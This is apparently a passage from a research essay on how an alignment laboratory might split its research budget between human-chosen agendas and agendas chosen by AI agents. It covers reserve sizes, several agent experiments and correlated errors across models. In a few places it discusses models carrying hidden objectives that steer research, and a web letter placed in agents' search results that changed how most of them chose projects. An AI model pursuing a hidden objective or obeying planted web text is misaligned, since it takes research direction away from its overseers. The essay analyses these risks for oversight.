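An AI system trained on its reviewers' approval will have learned their preferences, so if those reviewers also control the reserve, they may fund more of the agendas the system would choose anyway. The reserve would protect a laboratory better if it were controlled by people whose judgements played no part in the training, such as outside academics or researchers from another team.

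A reserve also does not prevent mistakes in carrying out the work. If the agents misread a certain kind of result, they will misread it in human-chosen projects too. A laboratory that worries about this needs people, or a different AI system, to check some of the results from those projects.

### The cost of a reserve

Let m be the AI system's taste multiplier (called a earlier), with human-chosen research again yielding 1 per unit of budget. With a budget of 1, full delegation yields m. With a reserve of r, the AI system directs the remaining 1 − r, and the total is

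value = (1 − r)m + r

The difference is r(m − 1). Dividing by m gives the loss as a share of what full delegation would have achieved:

loss = r(1 − 1/m)

| Taste multiplier m | Loss with a 10% reserve | Loss with a 20% reserve | Loss with a 40% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | gain of 10% | gain of 20% | gain of 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| No limit | 10% | 20% | 40% |

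However good the AI system's taste becomes, a 20 percent reserve can waste at most 20 percent of the budget. Even if human-chosen research were worthless by comparison, the AI system would still direct the other 80 percent. The human menu in the previous section doesn't limit losses in this way, because a weak human judge affects every decision.

The formula assumes that agents carry out both the reserved and the unreserved work. If people did the reserved work and got only 1/k as much done per unit of budget, the loss would be r(1 − 1/(km)). If human and AI taste were equally good (m = 1) but people got a tenth as much done per unit of budget (k = 10), a 20 percent reserve would lose 18 percent of the value, all of it because people did work that agents could have done.

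The reserve's effect may be easier to judge as a delay. At m = 2.3, a programme with a 20 percent reserve needs about 13.5 months to produce what full delegation would produce in 12. At m = 10 it needs 14.6 months, and it can never need more than 15. Measuring the delay also works when research speeds up later research, where the loss in value can exceed the reserve's share. If a field's capability would double every year under full delegation, and the reserve slows that growth by 11 percent, then after five years the field will have improved about 22-fold instead of 32-fold. That is a loss of almost a third, but the field will reach 32-fold less than eight months late.

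Assuming constant returns may overstate the value lost to the reserve. With the square-root returns described earlier, and human agendas separate from the AI system's, a 20 percent reserve raises the total value by about 9 percent at m = 2.3 and lowers it by only 6 percent at m = 10. The reserve compares less favourably if the AI system would have spread the money over just as many agendas. Some AI-chosen agendas may also need a minimum budget, and a cut of a fifth could then stop one of them entirely.

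### A fixed share, a minimum or a schedule

The simplest rule is to reserve a fixed share of the budget, say 20 percent every year. Everyone then knows in advance how much of it people will control, and nobody has to argue for that share again whenever an AI system makes an attractive proposal. But people may have three worthwhile agendas one year and none the next, so a fixed share works better if they can carry unspent money forward.

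A minimum share guarantees people at least 20 percent of the budget and lets them take more. This protects against gradual erosion, where each decision to move a little more money to the AI system seems sensible, but after a few years people have none left. People could still take 60 percent, so a laboratory worried about cost would also need a maximum.

A maximum alone does not protect a budget. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let programme officers fund small projects at their own discretion through its Small Grants for Exploratory Research. Seiken reports in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* that they could spend no more than 5 percent of a programme's annual budget this way. An officer who made no such grants would have complied with this limit.

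A reserve could also shrink on a schedule. Suppose it starts at 40 percent and halves each year, to 20, 10 and then 5 percent, while the taste multiplier rises from 1.2 to 2.3, 5 and 10. The yearly losses are then 7, 11, 8 and 4.5 percent. A fixed 20 percent reserve would lose 3, 11, 16 and 18 percent. The schedule looks good here because AI taste improved as forecast. If the multiplier instead stayed at 0.8, the laboratory would still give the AI more of the budget each year, even though its taste was worse than people's. A schedule therefore makes most sense as a default that people can stop if the evidence contradicts the forecast.

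A reserve can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. If the laboratory defines it as a fixed amount of compute, and total compute doubles every year, a 20 percent reserve will be 2.5 percent after three years. Keeping the percentage constant has a different problem: the same few people have to spend eight times as much compute. They may end up running larger versions of the same questions, where each extra chip adds less. The minimum-share rule seems best for a laboratory that can't measure the multiplier, with the minimum set low enough for people to spend it well. (Minimax regret would suggest a size for the reserve, but only to someone who can justify its bounds.)

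### Two experiments with human starting points

Two projects at Anthropic tested whether research agents do better when people give them somewhere to start. The results appear to conflict.

In the weak-to-strong project described earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They compared two teams of nine agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent in one team received a different research direction, while the other team received none. The directions were deliberately vague. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two examples, using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and reweighting the training data. Agents in both teams then chose their own ideas and experiments and shared their findings.

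The team with distinct directions improved faster and recovered 97 percent of the performance gap. The team without directions recovered much less, though still almost three times the human baseline of 23 percent.

The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. Agents with directions stayed spread out across the families, while those without quickly concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Several of the agents with directions also succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so a team that had funded only the approaches those researchers expected to work would have missed some good methods.

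Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. During development, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. These ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents that were committed to an idea wasted compute on it, when they would otherwise have switched after an early bad result. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than when they organised themselves, though the researchers did not test either finding at full scale.

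Chen and colleagues tested human ideas more directly. They studied ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks. For each failure, a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small model, with about half an hour on one chip per method. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these results across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

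For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

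The comparison is uneven because the researchers submitted a written idea and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. A researcher who could run 150 experiments would presumably improve too. The results do show that eight hours of expert thought was a poor substitute for a day of trial and error.

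Next, in a fairer test of human direction, thirty new runs each began with one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it, and they could abandon it only after a fair trial. In another thirty runs, the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups reached similar scores.

The longer web version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, adds a test of whether variety helps. On jailbreaks, teams of five agents received either no human idea, one idea that all five shared, or five different ideas, one per agent, with seven runs of each kind. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. The five different ideas created more variety at the start, equivalent to about 3.7 equally used families of methods, against 2.8 for a shared idea. But that advantage disappeared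 within about 20 methods, and in the second half all the teams were down to the equivalent of about 1.3 families.

The results conflict less if we separate the benefit of spreading agents out from the benefit of human taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found evidence that spreading helps. Their comparison does not show that people picked good directions, because no team received directions chosen by an AI system or at random. They say it is debatable whether such research needs taste or "just diversity". Chen and colleagues tested the value of human ideas and found no measurable benefit. Their test of spreading was weaker because the variety they introduced soon disappeared.

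It is less clear why variety lasted in one experiment and not the other. Vague directions may last longer, because an agent can keep having new ideas about interpretability but will eventually finish testing one specific method. Chen and colleagues' agents also started from a shared survey of the literature, which steered them towards its dominant method. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. Converging early on a good answer may do little harm if the literature already contains one. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran only one team of each kind.

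Other experiments also suggest that a brief instruction to try something different has little lasting effect. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), agents continued a project in several branches, half of which began with an order to try a different approach. Those branches won 46 percent of 178 rounds, about what would be expected by chance. A standing allowance for different approaches may work better. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports that its agents converged on one model design, then explored widely again once "diversity budgets" took effect. These budgets resemble a reserve on a small scale, although wider exploration does not necessarily produce better results.

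The shared literature survey also complicates the result on human taste, because it came mostly from human research and every team read it, including those without a human idea. Chen and colleagues note that their comparison therefore tests whether one more human idea helps agents that have already read the published ones, not whether human ideas help at all. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer whether or not someone was pressing it to lie.

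Both experiments also had measurable outcomes, so an agent that started with a poor idea found out within hours and moved on. The starting point therefore had little influence on the result. An alignment agenda with no score may run for a year before anyone suspects it was a mistake, which makes the choice of starting point much more important. Neither experiment shows who would choose it better.

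People had also already made the most consequential choices, namely which problems to study and how to score them. Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed the gap by 2 percent and widened it by 12 percent. The poor choice of measure had led to a method that did not carry over to other benchmarks, whereas the human ideas for methods had made no visible difference. This suggests that a laboratory should use the reserve for choosing questions and measures, and leave the methods to the agents whenever there is a good way to score them.

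### If the AI system really does choose better

The case for a reserve has so far depended on doubts about AI taste, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep deciding which questions matter even without those doubts. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers at the main tasks of science, but not that it shares human values.

They argue that one of science's indispensable aims is lasting human understanding of the world in the service of human ends. They conclude that the scientific community must still be able to understand and contest the results of work it delegates, and that accountable humans must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

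Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI system with a perfect grasp of human values could not replace people in choosing research questions. They compare the choice to an election. If a machine could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would still not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, a community partly works out what it cares about by arguing over priorities, and an AI system that chose for it would bypass that process.

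The analogy is persuasive when the question is about values, such as whether to study risks to privacy before risks of fraud. It is much weaker when the question is factual, such as whether interpretability or better behavioural tests will detect more deception. That question has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and a vote would not help find it. Choosing an alignment agenda usually involves both kinds of question.

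Delay also does more harm in safety research than the analogy suggests. If slower research leads a company to deploy a system before anyone discovers its flaw, the people harmed have lost some control over their lives too. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can die because research is led by humans when AI could find a cure sooner. In exceptional cases they would let AI do the research without human understanding, provided that the people affected or their representatives decide this democratically and disclose it, and that the results get priority for later study. Even then, they would have humans choose the questions. They don't fully explain why urgency can suspend the requirement that humans understand the research but never the requirement that humans choose the questions, when a badly chosen question can waste as much time as a slow method.

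People could also set the aims and leave the choice of projects to the AI system. A laboratory's staff, or the public, might decide that detecting deception before deployment matters most, and an AI system could then pick the agendas most likely to achieve it. This would preserve much of what a reserved budget is meant to protect, without setting any money aside. Heidari and Mohseni go some way towards accepting this arrangement. They welcome agendas proposed by AI and would delegate many routine choices, as long as people set the standards and can reject what they are offered. However, they count research priorities among the decisions important enough for human deliberation.

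Their argument therefore doesn't fit a 20 percent reserve very well. If accountable people must judge which questions matter, they must do so for the whole budget, and a laboratory that hands the other 80 percent to an AI system doesn't meet that requirement. A laboratory could meet it with no reserve if it is enough for people to set aims and standards.

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people need a way to check AI systems that does not depend on those systems, which is a reason to reserve some budget for agendas that humans choose. Someone who has set an aim has to notice when the chosen projects stop serving it, and that is hard for a person who has not chosen and followed an agenda in years. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be somewhat weaker if researchers had verifiably solved alignment, but nobody has, and the check matters most in an alignment laboratory. This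 supports a modest reserve even when the AI system probably chooses better, but it can't justify a large one, since keeping people competent takes much less than half the budget.

### Set-asides in science funding

Research funders have run schemes like this for decades to protect unusual ideas from cautious committees. The schemes show what happens when a funder exempts part of its budget from its usual way of choosing projects. They provide no evidence on how human choices compare with an AI's, because they replaced one kind of human judgement with another, or with chance.

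The NSF's exploratory grants were among the largest such schemes. Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated them for the agency in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scheme made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, and more than 10 percent of the projects had transformative results. The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary grants would have met the same standard.

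The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has run a separate scheme called 1000 Ideas since 2019, with grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. A board screens anonymous applications, a jury decides which are good enough to fund, and a partial lottery picks among those. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis that compared the scheme with the fund's conventional grants. In 1000 Ideas, applicants' past citations had less influence on who won, while signs of novelty and work across disciplines had more. Citations of the resulting papers also varied more. About a quarter of grant holders said their projects had not achieved their original aims, though most had no trouble publishing.

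A wider spread is worth having if the funder can spot the successes and give them more money. In alignment research, this depends on people recognising successes, and citations would be a poor guide. The evaluation also favoured keeping the scheme separate, because uncertainty and failure are hard to protect inside a mainstream programme. A human reserve probably needs similar protection. If its agendas had to compete with the AI system's on expected results each quarter, the money would soon no longer be reserved for agendas that humans choose.

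The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports on a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Around 60 percent of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose by about 70 percent, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. The academy does not yet know whether the research is better. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this design is flawed because a proposal above the threshold can lose to a clearly worse one.

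New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a similar lottery since 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated it as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). They followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The intervals are wide (0.67 to 1.39 for papers), so a substantial benefit remains possible. The trial compared funding with no funding, so it can't show whether a lottery picks better projects than a committee. But if nearly four years of data on 88 people could not clearly detect the effect of receiving a grant, a laboratory will struggle to detect the effect of who chose its agendas.

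Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the others. Under the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three reviewers rate each anonymous application, each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the Danish foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. The rationale is that averaging scores favours proposals nobody dislikes over those that one person finds brilliant and others reject. The foundation has used such votes since 2017, but *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) finds no evidence yet on whether they lead to better research than other selection rules. The published study of the scheme covers only how grant holders perceive risk. The NSF has proposed its own trials.

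A laboratory could build its reserve from votes like these. If ten researchers each had one vote a year, and an average agenda cost 2 percent of the budget, the reserve would be 20 percent of the budget. Each agenda would have a named person responsible for it, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, and no committee could reject an unusual idea by averaging its members' scores. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, explains that reviewers who vote before hearing other opinions are more independent, but may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. Voting afterwards can prevent this, but reviewers may then be reluctant to back a proposal that everyone else dislikes. In a laboratory, researchers could name their agendas before seeing the AI system's ranking and replace any that the system then funds itself.

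Measuring the effect would take years. Feliciani notes that few projects win funding only because of such a vote. Even if all ten votes each year went to agendas that the AI system would have rejected, the laboratory would have only 50 cases after five years, many of them unfinished.

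## Spreading direction over several AI systems

A human reserve limits how much of a laboratory's research depends on AI judgement, but a single AI system may still direct the rest. The laboratory could divide control of that part of the budget among several AI systems, because if one has a blind spot, the others may not share it.

A laboratory can combine the systems' choices by averaging their scores for each proposal and funding the proposals with the highest averages. It can also give each system its own budget, or have each system list several promising options, assign them weights, and choose among them by a weighted random draw. Averaging is meant to produce one better answer, while the other two methods let the laboratory try more directions.

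### What makes two systems different

The easiest way to get several AI systems is to run copies of one model. Copies have the same knowledge and preferences, so they often make the same choice. In *The Same Dice*, a small online experiment by Artificial Wasteland, forty copies of a Claude model were told to name a number from 1 to 100, and all of them said 37. When told to choose a number that few of the others would pick, 18 of the forty chose 60, because they had all used the same session identifier to generate a random number.

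Over a long project, copies of the same AI system can diverge further by chance. *Fork-and-Flush* found that independent runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at quite different scores, with each run apparently stuck among similar ideas. Its method splits the agent into parallel branches at intervals and continues from the best one. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 44 percent compared with picking the best of several separate runs at the same cost. But the method needs a score to tell which branch is best.

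Models from one developer usually share some training data and methods. Models from different developers have less in common, though they all learn from much of the same public internet. A laboratory can also use a single model and vary its instructions or the papers it starts from.

If a model has a hidden objective, its copies probably have it too, and new instructions are unlikely to remove it. So only a different model offers much protection against deliberate steering, and only if its training did not produce a similar objective.

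### Averaging the systems' scores

Suppose that n judges are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of c. Averaging their scores leaves this share of one judge's error variance:

share of error variance left = c + (1 − c)/n

The judges' common errors contribute c, however many judges there are. Only the rest shrinks as n grows. With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the share left is 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 68 percent. Dividing 1 by this share gives the equivalent number of fully independent judges, here about 1.5.

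| Error correlation c | 2 judges count as | 5 judges count as | 20 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Using five judges instead of one improves the choice of proposals only modestly when their errors are correlated. A single judge with a selection accuracy of 0.6, choosing among ten proposals, gains 0.92 spreads over a random pick. Averaging five such judges raises the gain to 1.04 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 1.32 if their errors are independent.

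Averaging does not reduce a bias that every judge shares. If each system overrates projects with quick results by ten points, their average will too, whether there are five systems or five hundred.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the chance of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. All three overestimated it, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Averaging their estimates would leave a bias of 11 points, which is worse than using Claude alone.

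The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of human forecasters. By the formula, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. However, Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), and part of that gap comes from the unpredictability of the event. If two forecasters sensibly said 50 percent for every coin toss, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The figure therefore overstates how far the models share mistakes in judgement. Nobody has measured the correlation for judging research agendas, and it could be well below 0.77 or above it.

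Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas closely resembled those of the models. This is weak evidence because it covers so few areas, but it suggests that the models learned some biases from people. If so, a laboratory's human selectors could share the biases of its whole panel of AI systems.

### Giving each system its own budget

Separate budgets can be worthwhile even when the systems' judgement is too similar for averaging to help. Suppose each direction has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. With five independent directions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

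1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67 percent

Directions chosen by similar systems tend to succeed or fail together. A simple way to model this is to assume that, with probability c, all five directions have the same outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. If c is 0.6, the chance of at least one success is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 67, or 39 percent, which is still almost double the 20 percent chance with one direction.

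But five directions must share one budget. If a fifth of the money gave each direction only a fifth of the original chance, even five independent directions would have an 18 percent chance of producing a success, slightly lower than if all the money went to one. Separate budgets help when a small amount of money is enough to show whether a direction is promising, so they suit pilot studies better than agendas that need large training runs.

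*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much results from the two approaches can differ. The best of 15 models answered 90.5 percent of the legal questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent, because models that were wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. Somebody would also have to know which model to believe on each question. Likewise, funding five research directions guarantees some useful knowledge only if people can recognise the direction that worked.

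AI systems with separate budgets may also all reject the same proposals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of up to 20 companies that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 companies, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement was not necessarily all error. But an unusual research proposal that one AI system ranks low could likewise be ranked low by all the others and get no funding.

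### How similar the systems are

Kim and colleagues also measured shared mistakes directly, by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

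Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to two models' agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after accounting for their accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. If that holds for research taste, a laboratory that uses only the strongest systems will also get some of the most similar ones. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern, since two good models that both answer a question correctly are counted as making the same mistake if the key is wrong.

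Shared errors also weaken the checks AI systems can perform on one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, the marking model overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It especially overrated models from its own developer. An AI system that reviews another's proposals may likewise approve mistakes they have in common.

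Open-ended tasks are closer to proposing research, but the similarity of models' answers is harder to measure on them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors involving time, and reported that nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this description inaccurate. The original team had shared data from 43 models with them, in which a river appeared in 90 percent of answers, weaving appeared in 3 percent, and there were many rarer images.

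Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original measure of similarity counted many different ideas as alike. Pairs of answers with different ideas passed its main threshold 20 to 32 percent of the time because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. They tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

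The largest comparison of actual research ideas is Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026). They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas using five language models and five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps such as searching, criticising and revising. They then used a text-comparison model to measure the average distance between ideas in the same area, where a greater distance means more variety.

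| Ideas compared within one research area | Average distance |
|---|---|
| All AI ideas | 0.554 |
| Ideas from different language models | 0.570 |
| Ideas from different agent frameworks | 0.572 |
| Human papers | 0.599 |

Using a different model or framework therefore closed well under half of the gap to human papers. More elaborate frameworks did not do much better, although all of them used prompts that called for novel ideas. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the comparison, produced the narrowest set of ideas, with a distance of 0.518. The other four models were fairly small and open-weight, so it is unclear whether stronger models generally produce a narrower range of ideas. AI-written ideas may also look more alike than they are because they share a format and style.

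Another result is more worrying because it suggests that several systems may not raise different questions. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas contained a research question that was not in the agent's starting papers, while 90.4 percent contained a new method. If the systems mostly keep the questions in the papers they read, five systems that read the same papers will propose five sets of methods for the same questions.

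This suggests that changing the starting papers may increase variety more than changing the model. Tang and Yang did not compare the two changes, but they found that AI ideas stayed much closer to their starting papers than later human papers did. Agents that start from different papers should therefore produce different ideas. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents with separate directions kept trying a range of methods, while those without soon converged on a few.

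Changing only the wording of a request seems less dependable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings that asked for more original metaphors. All five increased the measured variety of the text, and the most effective ones cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

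Different instructions can make AI judges give different scores. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a community of about ten thousand AI agents in which AI-run laboratories filed some 150 proposals and a panel of AI judges decided which ones received grants. The judges told to assess method and value scored within a point of each other on average, while the judge told to assess boldness differed from them by about twelve. This gap does not make the boldness judge independent, because taking twelve points off every proposal would leave the ranking unchanged.

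AI systems from different developers may also agree about what is important. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models from several developers how they would run an AI company or distribute philanthropic money. The models largely agreed about which causes deserved priority, and disagreed more about human authority over AI. The test was exploratory, took two weeks and cost under $20. But prioritizing causes is similar to choosing a research agenda, and a second developer's models would have added less variety to the priorities than one might expect.

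### A community of 936 agents

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of many AI systems doing research side by side. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

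*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints, without seeing the authors' names, and rated the agents' rigour about 2 points higher on a 10-point scale. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and the human papers led on novelty by only 0.39 points.

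The difference in new ideas was much larger in continual learning, which studies how models can acquire new skills without losing old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90 percent contributed something new to the field, such as a method, a benchmark or a previously unreported phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of 125 agent studies. This comparison favours the humans, because their papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies had not gone through such a selection. The agents also mostly ran small experiments on open-weight models, which may have given them less opportunity to introduce something new. Even so, using 936 agents did not by itself produce a wide range of research.

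In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. A laboratory that wants variety should therefore keep its systems from seeing one another's results too early, even though some will then repeat failed work. The agents also shared blind spots, because many ran on the same model families.

Running the code was a better safeguard against shared blind spots than asking for another opinion. Reviewers that only read the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an editor turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data, the results overturned the main conclusion in 77 of the 156 cases where the criticism was major. A choice of research agenda can't be checked this way in advance, so the similarity between reviewers matters more for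 that choice.

### Drawing from weighted options

Agents can crowd onto the same project without seeing one another's work. *Agora* (2026), a system that lets AI researchers share their experiments, illustrates the problem. Workers that each build on the best-scoring result tend to make the same choice, leaving the alternatives untouched. *Agora* estimates how many distinct ideas the workers are pursuing, counting similar ones together, and considers variety when it ranks what to try next.

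Averroes Labs tested whether a random draw could keep AI agents from crowding into the same safety research projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when 120 frontier agents each chose a safety project, their choices were as concentrated as an even split over about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

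The figure of 890 projects can exceed the number of agents, 120, because it describes how often their choices coincide. If agents choose independently and evenly among 60 projects, any two have a 1 in 60 chance of picking the same one, so about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs will match. With 890 projects, about 8 pairs will match. The agents would cover about 52 projects in the first case and about 112 in the second. The draw would therefore roughly double the number of projects under way, even though the headline figure rises fifteenfold. Its advantage would be larger with thousands of agents.

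The procedure that Averroes Labs recommends has these steps:

1. The agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists 2 or 3 example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight for how much promising work it contains. It does not lower the weight of options that seem crowded, because the draw deals with that.
3. It picks one option with a real random number generator, since models are bad at choosing at random in their heads.
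4. It divides the chosen option into narrower ones and repeats the process until it reaches a single question that a first experiment could test.

The draw was essential, since agents that listed options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. Under the full procedure, each agent still writes the options and sets their weights, so its judgement affects the result. The procedure cannot select a direction that no agent thinks of, and if all the agents underrate slow theoretical work, they will all give it a low weight.

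The study's main gap is that Averroes Labs could not measure how much the draw lowers project quality. The draw helps only if the agents are reasonably good at telling which options are worth trying. Suppose two agents see the same three projects, worth 4, 3.5 and 2.5, and doing a project twice is worth no more than doing it once. If both take their favourite, they produce 4 between them. If each draws with weights of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the average value of an agent's project falls to 3.45, but the two together produce about 5.7 on average. If the other two projects were really worth only 0.5 each and the agents kept the same weights, the draw would produce about 3.1 on average, less than the favourite alone.

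In the original example, someone who could assign the two agents to different projects would get 7.5, which is better than any draw. A laboratory that controls all its agents should usually assign them this way. The draw is more useful when many organisations run agents that can't coordinate, or when assigning projects would give whoever makes the assignments too much control over the direction. Duplication also has some value in alignment research, where a second study can show that the first was wrong.

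Averroes Labs then tried to spread the procedure by writing a letter to AI agents. It ran about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction and put a link to the letter in their search results. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The letter's purpose is benign, but if one web page can change how most agents choose their projects, several AI systems that search the same internet may all adopt the same bad advice. A laboratory that relies on separate systems for protection should control what those systems read while they choose projects.

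### Whether variety improves the research

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on whether varied ideas help research agents. It covered 11,000 attempts by agents at 75 machine-learning competitions, where an agent earned a medal if its result ranked high enough against human entrants. Agents that considered a wider range of model types in their first few ideas won more medals. But the stronger models also had more varied ideas, so model strength could explain both the variety and the medals.

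To separate the two, they kept the model the same and told some agents to produce similar ideas. In 40 percent of tasks, agents without this instruction considered at most two types of model in their first five ideas. With the instruction, this rose to 70 percent of tasks. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one agent framework and 8.4 with another.

This is good evidence that forcing an agent to produce similar ideas harms its results. It is weaker evidence that adding variety to a normal agent would help, because Audran-Reiss and colleagues only reduced variety. The experiment also removed a prompt to try both simple and advanced solutions, which may have helped for reasons other than variety. Every agent could also test its ideas and keep the best one. Without such a test, a more varied set of ideas also contains more bad ideas that somebody might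 mistake for good ones.

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates the longer-term effects on a community of 100 researchers. Each researcher's methods and beliefs were represented as a string of 20 zeros and ones. How much each digit contributed to a researcher's result depended on five others, so a change that improved one digit's contribution could reduce that of others. Researchers could change one digit, copy a more successful colleague, or ask an AI adviser, and they accepted the adviser's suggestion only if it improved their own result.

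When all the researchers shared an adviser that passed on part of a leading colleague's solution, the community did well at first but then settled on a poor solution. An adviser that worked out the best suggestion for each researcher did better as long as researchers consulted it rarely. When they consulted it often, the community again settled too early, and the best results came from a community in which only half the researchers had access to the adviser.

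Sharing helpful advice was enough to make these communities settle too early, since researchers adopted only the suggestions that improved their own results. The finding is therefore relevant even to a laboratory whose AI system has excellent judgement. But the size of the effect depends on how the model represents research. In a second version, where the personalised adviser took the place of trial and error rather than the place of copying colleagues, giving everyone access usually worked best.

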